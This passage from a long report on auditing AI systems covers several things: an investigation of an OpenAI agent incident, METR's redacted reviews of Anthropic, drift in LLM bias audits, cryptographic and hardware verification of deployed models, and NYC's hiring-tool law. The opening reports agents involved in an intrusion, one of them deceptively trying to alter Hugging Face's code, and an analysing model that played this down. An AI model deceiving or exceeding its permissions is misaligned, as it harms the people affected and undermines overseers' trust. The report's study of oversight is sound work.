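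About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators could therefore reconstruct what the agents had done but couldn't rerun the model to see what it would do in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR has said a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data, neither of which the investigators could do.

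The investigators got more data than OpenAI first offered. The original plan was a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, they relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

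Nobody could read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The investigators used extra computing power to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. This let them cover far more evidence, but they had to trust a model that was itself under investigation, as about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and another played down an agent's deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have caught any.

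OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report marks it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions. This resembles Brundage and colleagues' warning about auditors who hope for future access. The investigators stand by their findings, and the admission is a good reason to believe they tried to be fair, but a regulator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had to make such compromises.

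At Anthropic, the main limitation was on what METR could publish. METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based partly on a benchmark index, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers.

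METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it.

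Readers at least know roughly how much they are missing. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on that information. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that right, an auditor might have had to present the same estimate as if the published evidence supported it.

METR also disagreed with the company despite the redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It could say this because it had read the private version of the risk report and other internal data.

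Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risks from agents inside their companies. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

### The same model name a year later

Even when an auditor gets everything they need and reports accurately, the report describes the model only on the day of the test, and people may rely on it for much longer. New York City, for instance, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

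In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a fairness audit stays accurate that long. Language models acting as a venture capital fund each received a startup pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same three countries.

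Each test of one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls, 25 for each of 216 founder profiles. Facchini ran tests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. The preference for elite graduates was useful because it was large enough to track over time. Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route and under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts again. It gave elite graduates €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Measured in standard deviations of the amounts (Cohen's d), the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. The advantage for founders with French names, which had been 0.30, disappeared. The penalty for attending a Chinese university shrank by 60%, and the penalty for attending a British one shrank by 79%.

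Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But no individual change was statistically significant once Facchini allowed for the founders having only 36 different names. Repeating the September 2026 test five weeks later gave almost the same premium (0.38), so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the fall since 2025.

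The cause is unknown. OpenAI could have changed the software or hardware that runs the model, or replaced the model behind the name, and the answers alone don't show which. Facchini's 2025 records also don't include the model name that OpenAI's system returned, so the only evidence of which model was used earlier is the code that requested it.

Findings can't safely be assumed to hold for a year either. The premium from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the five weeks between the last two rounds, although the model's name and settings stayed the same. The rise was statistically significant even after allowing for the number of names.

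### What carried over to newer models

Facchini also compared the four models from 2025 with the newer models their providers offered a year later. The preference for elite graduates appeared in all 16 tests on the original pitch, across five providers. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on pitches for six kinds of business and found a clear premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

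The size and form of the preference did change. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The newer model funded them 33 percentage points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have thought that the preference had weakened.

A regulator could reach different verdicts on the two DeepSeek models. Based on Facchini's figures, the older model funded about 62% of elite graduates and 56% of the rest, an impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) of 0.89. The newer model funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. Under a common American rule of thumb for hiring, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. If that rule applied to education, only the newer model would fail.

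Facchini argues that the whole class of models shares the bias, probably because they learn from similar data, but that an audit result applies only to the model tested, on the date of the test. Regulators could therefore audit several models of a class together. A fund could learn from such an audit that its next model will probably favour elite graduates too, but not by how much. An auditor would still need to test each new model before certifying that it stayed within a numerical limit.

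The comparison is limited because only OpenAI's older and newer models ran on the same day. For that pair, the change in the elite premium wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the other three pairs, the difference between the models could include changes the provider made to the older model during the year. This makes the cause of the difference less certain, but the cause doesn't matter to a fund that uses the newer model and has an audit of the older one.

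### How much notice providers give

A firm could repeat its audit after each model change if it knew when the changes happened. Facchini read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes to it. The promises of notice appear in documentation, which the companies can edit at any time.

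| Company | Promised notice before it retires a generally available model | What happened to models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months' notice for the 2024 version of Mistral Large |
| Google | None for stable versions | Three and a half months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 remains available until at least September 2027 |
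| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. Two cases are too few to show that providers usually break such promises, but a firm that planned its next audit around the promised six months could have been left without a valid audit.

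These periods cover retirement, which has a date, but smaller changes may not have one. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that a fixed model name will always refer to the same model, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. It announced this in its changelog, but a firm that didn't read the changelog could have kept citing an audit of a model it was no longer using.

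Facchini wants providers to announce changes and wants each change to trigger a new audit. That would deal with replacements and retirements. To detect unannounced changes, a firm would also need to repeat a small fixed test every few weeks.

### Confirming that the deployed model is the audited one

The simplest check is a version record. Facchini proposes that every response identify the exact model version that produced it. A firm could store this with each decision and see when the version no longer matches the one audited. The record costs almost nothing and would expose replacements that providers make openly, such as Google's. But the provider writes it, so an auditor who doubts the provider has no reason to trust the record. In 2026 the model names in Facchini's logs always matched those in the requests, so the names didn't show why Claude's behaviour had changed.

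An auditor can test for a change without the provider's help by asking the same questions on two dates and comparing the answers. This works well for large changes, but the auditor first has to know how much the model normally varies. Within one test, GPT-5.6 Sol's premium went from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second.

Partial substitution is even harder to detect. Suppose a provider saves money by sending 5% of a lender's requests to a cheaper model whose approval rate is 20 percentage points lower. The overall approval rate falls by only one percentage point. If about half of applicants normally get a loan, the auditor would need roughly 40,000 queries at each date for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A provider that recognised the auditor's queries could also send them all to the audited model. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems also warn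 that a provider can evade statistical fingerprinting.

Under a proposed protocol called CommitLLM, the provider commits to a record of its computation, which an auditor can check afterwards. In a related method, the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's hidden layers with its answer. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) report in *TOPLOC* that such fingerprints can reveal unauthorised changes to the model. To check a fingerprint, somebody has to run the same model and compare the results. That is easy for models whose weights are public, but for Claude or GPT the auditor would need access to the weights or have to trust someone who has it.

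Hardware attestation avoids this problem. A suitable chip measures the software and model it has loaded and signs the result with a key built in by the manufacturer. The auditor compares the signed measurement with one from the day of the audit, without needing to see the weights. Anthropic has described a related system, Confidential Inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read users' data.

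Companies can use attestation now, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, but Nvidia's guarantee for the H100, a widely used AI chip, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A customer who worries about hackers may accept that exclusion. It is a more serious gap for an auditor, because the company under audit may own the chips and can take them apart in private. Attestation is therefore better at detecting mistakes and unauthorised changes by employees than deliberate evasion by a determined company.

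A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then accompany each answer with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it, without revealing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such proofs to tie a published test result to a particular model. If the provider also supplied proofs for its everyday answers under the same commitment, a user could confirm that the tested model was still in use.

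The obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model, and offered checks that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In November, Anthropic released its FlashProve prototype, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

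That is too much overhead for every answer but perhaps not for a sample. If the overhead is in computing power, proving one answer in 1,000 would increase a provider's computing by about 7% to 10%. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before the auditor chose which to check. If it had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the provider couldn't supply a valid proof for it.

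*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants in a workshop on AI verification thought proving which version is running was feasible and commercially useful. Such proof would also expose tampering by an insider, which gives developers their own reason to want it.

A proof about the weights covers only the weights. Facchini notes that on 1 July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A proof of the weights would have matched before and after, even for a question that the new filter blocked. To cover such changes, the auditor would also have to record fingerprints of the filters, system prompt and settings, and the provider would have to prove that it was still using the recorded versions.

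## What legally required audits have changed

New York City was the first place in the world to require companies to have commercial AI systems audited. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that assesses job applicants or employees seeking promotion.

### What Local Law 144 requires

Under the law, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

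The audit is mostly arithmetic. If the tool picks applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members that the tool advances. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb of 0.8 for these ratios, is not a legal limit.

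Local Law 144 sets no passing score. It doesn't require employers to act on audit results, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. A company whose tool advances men twice as often as women can comply by publishing that fact. The company may still be breaking discrimination law, but the department leaves such claims to the city's human rights commission.

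The law's supporters expected publicity to improve the tools. They reasoned that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would choose fairer ones to protect their reputations and stay out of court (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

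Many employers without an audit may still be complying with the law, because it applies only to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same scoring software and have different obligations. A company that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and CV 30% each needs an audit, but one that gives the score and the interview 40% each and the CV 20% doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies.

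Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it keeps private or has posted somewhere obscure. Researchers can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers are required to have an audit. When the researchers followed up by email, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

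Most firms in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, and the students searched only four months after enforcement began. But published audits remained rare. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched until November 2024 and found reports from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public comments on the department's draft rules and found that civil society groups had predicted this problem, warning that the words "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves. The department kept the phrase, as industry wanted.

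### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. The city doesn't let auditors infer an applicant's group, and they must report how many applicants' group is unknown and leave those applicants out of the impact ratios.

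Omitting applicants who didn't state their sex can change the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women. Their selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. The tool also rejected 100 applicants who didn't state their sex, and this ratio excludes them.

| Who the 100 rejected applicants were | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
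|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 250 of 500 (50%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.84 |
| All women | 250 of 500 (50%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Half women, half men | 250 of 550 (45.5%) | 210 of 550 (38.2%) | 0.84 |
| All men | 250 of 600 (41.7%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.99 |

The published ratio of 0.84 is above the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio could be well below it. For reports that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a worst case for the published ratios. They assumed that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question and that the tool rejected every one. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is unlikely to hold, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as applicants whose group was known. These figures show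 how low the ratios could be and don't measure how many tools discriminate.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

Pooled data can hide a tool's results at a particular company. Employers that use the same tool may combine their records, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. An employer that supplied 500 of 50,000 applicant records would hardly affect the ratios, even if the tool advanced far fewer women there than elsewhere. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools seemed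 to contain results from the same analyses.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. The city allows this when there is too little real data, and it sets no requirements for the test data. In some cases, software had generated random scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores will make the groups look nearly equal whatever the real tool does, so such an audit cannot show whether the tool is biased.

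Some employers and auditors overwrote their old report by posting the new one at the same web address, which may be a sign of symbolic compliance. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with one from 2024. Even for those 13, they often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed or the auditor had used different data. The published audits therefore can't show whether hiring tools have become fairer since the law took effect.

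### What an impact ratio can't detect

Even with complete data, an impact ratio can miss discrimination if the calculation doesn't match how the employer uses the tool. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer might interview only the top 10%.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio calculated at the median is 1. But if the tool advances only the top 200 applicants, and they are 120 men and 80 women, it advances 12% of the men and 8% of the women, and the impact ratio is 0.67.

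The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool can identify good candidates. Software that chose applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample, but would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. An audit of whether a hiring tool works would have to compare its scores with another measure, such as later job performance.

The required calculations don't cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could get a good result. The law also doesn't cover software that searches CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet. An employer could use a biased tool to decide who hears about a job, then get a good audit result for the tool that assesses applicants.

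### Why so few published results look bad

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are compatible because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and the low ones were scattered at random, about half of reports that size would contain at least one.

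The tools may be less fair than either figure suggests, because employers can withhold bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, had a ratio below 0.8 for some group. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with low ratios for two groups. They couldn't find out why, and the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

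An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. A single violation that lasted a whole year would cost $547,500 at the highest rate, but publishing the audit could provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients to break the audit law. Casper and colleagues hoped to remove this weakness by making it dangerous not to keep records. Local Law 144 penalises a missing audit, but the penalty is small and an employer can avoid it by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

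The legal risk of publishing audit results has changed since these studies. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it. In December 2025, New York State expressly allowed such claims under its own law. Hall points out in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* that data from a bias audit could support such a claim. An employer with a poor result therefore has more reason both to replace the tool and to keep the audit private.

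Even an employer that publishes its audit has some control over the result. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the rules barely restrict which data to use, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed its applicants were half men and half women because the national population is. Some auditors guessed people's race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this.

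### What the city has enforced

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

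These companies had all published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful employers. But nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, and some may turn out to be harmless. The difference between one and 17 is better evidence of how well the department checks than of how many employers break the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The department also asks people to name the tool they are complaining about, but an applicant who never received the required notice is unlikely to know the tool's name.

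In its response, the department said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It had made a similar point before the review came out, when its commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had received few complaints about the law. But few complaints could reach the department, so their number is weak evidence of compliance. Mayuga also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed.

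The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had believed the law gave the department no power to look for violations itself. The Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did.

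Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner and a larger budget. In May 2026, Commissioner Levine told the council that the department was authorised to employ 561 people, more than ever before (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He listed actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still warned employers about what could happen if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

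Enforcement could become stricter soon. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new research and analytics division and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These steps add to the department's capacity, but a fine or a corrected audit would be better evidence that employers have to obey the law.

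### What employers changed

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. No audit records this change in conduct, because an employer that drops a tool has nothing left to audit. Its website looks the same as that of an employer that ignores the law. A count of published audits therefore misses this effect of the law, and nobody knows how many employers have done the same.

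Applicants don't necessarily benefit when an employer drops a tool, because people will assess them instead, and no law requires an audit of those people's bias. An employer could also keep its tool but give the score less weight, and the law would no longer cover the tool. Human judgment would then count for more, but outsiders would no longer have an audit to consult.

Some employers that did get an audit may have changed too. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. One auditor described clients who reacted to evidence of bias with denial, then despair, and finally acceptance, and said the process had made clients think about the responsible use of AI. Another said a written document had helped employees see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. Auditors have an interest in saying that audits do some good, but these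 auditors also criticised the law, which makes their account more credible. However, they described discussions and documents rather than repairs to the tools.

Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, so they often can't retrain a biased model themselves. They can ask the vendor to fix it, switch to another product or stop using such tools. Local Law 144 puts no duty on the vendor, partly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. One auditor had to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get the data for an audit.

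None of this evidence shows whether employers discriminate less. To find out, researchers would need hiring results from before and after July 2023 for both New York jobs and similar jobs elsewhere. They would also have to include employers that never published an audit.

### When the audited company has to answer

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the audit report must recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to produce an implementation report on what it has done in response. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures.

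| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer | The European Commission, based on the number of users in the EU |
| Who needs the audit | The employer that uses the tool | The platform that runs the system |
| What the auditor assesses | Impact ratios by sex and race | Whether the platform meets its duties under the Act |
| What must follow a bad result | Publication | A response to the recommendations, then publication of both reports |
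| Where the reports go | The employer's website | Regulators and the public |
| Highest fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Null compliance is much less of a problem under this design. The Commission names the platforms that need an audit, so a missing report is evidence of a violation. Platforms must also respond to their audits, so regulators have a list of promises to check the following year.

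A platform can act on an auditor's recommendation without changing its recommendation system. If an auditor recommends better records of how a platform assesses risks to children, the platform can improve the records and keep recommending the same videos. The platform writes the implementation report, so the report is evidence of what the platform says it did. To establish that the system changed, somebody would have to compare what it showed similar users before and after the audit.

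If audits under the Digital Services Act do lead to more changes, the duty to respond would be only one of several possible reasons, which a comparison of the two laws couldn't separate. A platform controls its own software, while most employers depend on a vendor. Possible fines are also far larger under the Act, and the Commission has only a few dozen services to watch, compared with many thousands of employers in New York.

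Other American states regulate hiring tools differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about a tool but doesn't require a bias audit. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut's courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Employers there will have a reason to test their tools, but they won't have to publish the results.

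Wright and colleagues suggest that New York could define covered tools by their purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit. They also propose a common repository for reports and a minimum impact ratio. The first two changes would make violations easier to find. A minimum ratio would give employers more reason to replace a biased tool, but also more reason to pick flattering data. The city would therefore need to specify which records auditors must use, and check some of the audits itself, before it set a minimum ratio.

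## What AI developers' own safety commitments have changed

Frontier developers made most of their safety promises voluntarily, unlike New York's employers, who publish their audits because a law requires it. Some of these promises have since become legally binding, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A promise constrains a developer only if the developer would have acted differently without it, which outsiders can rarely observe.

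### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including promises to test models, protect model weights and label AI-generated images. Apple joined in 2024. The Accord that six companies signed in 2026 is a separate agreement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on all of them. A company got a point only if its own public documents from before the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

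On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 (83%), and Apple did worst with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies best kept their promise to label AI-generated images and audio, with an average score of 92%. Half of them passed automatically because they made no such models, but the other half averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got no points. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because five companies scored points and none met all three indicators, so together they had at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

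These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it kept the details private, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But some disclosure is clearly possible, since at least one company met each of the three security indicators.

A point can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments were vague enough that two researchers, scoring independently, disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and the team then resolved the differences.

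Even a perfect record of what companies did wouldn't show what their commitments changed. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they did.

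### What the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did, but six others, including Mistral, did not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks for the AI safety organisation SaferAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths.

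Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers chose a demanding standard, so low scores were likely in such a young industry. A framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, which indicates what companies could already promise.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
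|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most on oversight by adopting each other's practices. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, which other industries have practised for decades. Setting limits on risk looks harder, because even the best existing practices score poorly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

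The ranking depends more on wording than on conduct. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. But AI Lab Watch, a rating that also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third.

Vague wording often makes it impossible for auditors to tell whether a company has kept a promise. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A developer that promises only to consider a pause when risks become "severe" can release almost any model without breaking that promise.

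SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their safety commitments vague, because a precise commitment creates a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as violating a framework remains legally unclear.

They also describe two cases at xAI. First, the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Second, an earlier draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, contained no such thresholds. The order of events is documented, but xAI's motive isn't, and the draft did not bind the company.

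### Safeguards and delays

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a framework changing a product. The policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability. In May 2025 the company activated one set of these safeguards, ASL-3, which included classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop the classifiers.

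The activation is documented, but the claim that the policy caused it comes from Anthropic itself. The claim is plausible because the policy set out the requirement in advance. However, Anthropic also notes that some competitors adopted similar classifiers, which it sees as a sign of its influence. Their adoption could equally mean that Anthropic would have built its own classifiers without the policy.

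According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for traffic from its human feedback vendors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of misuse. Outsiders learned of this gap between policy and practice from one of the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Its policy requires it to discuss noteworthy departures from its safeguards in these reports.

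Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, then released a version with broader safeguards under another name. Anthropic's safety policy sets no thresholds for cyberattacks, so it didn't require the delay. A company can delay a release for other reasons, such as its reputation or legal exposure, so a delay is weak evidence that a safety policy works.

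Some smaller promises are easier to check. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its log of policy updates. The company also sets itself public goals that it describes as nonbinding. One was to outperform all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed in October 2026, three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it published a target and a date that readers could hold it to.

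### How Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. It publishes a list of changes and keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can compare them. The table shows four revisions that loosened a requirement or made a threshold harder to reach.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full evaluations, instead of three | Short deadlines led to rushed testing | Its latest evaluations had been three days late |
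| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Misuse is more likely to come from users who get past the safeguards than from stolen weights | It activated ASL-3 in the same month |
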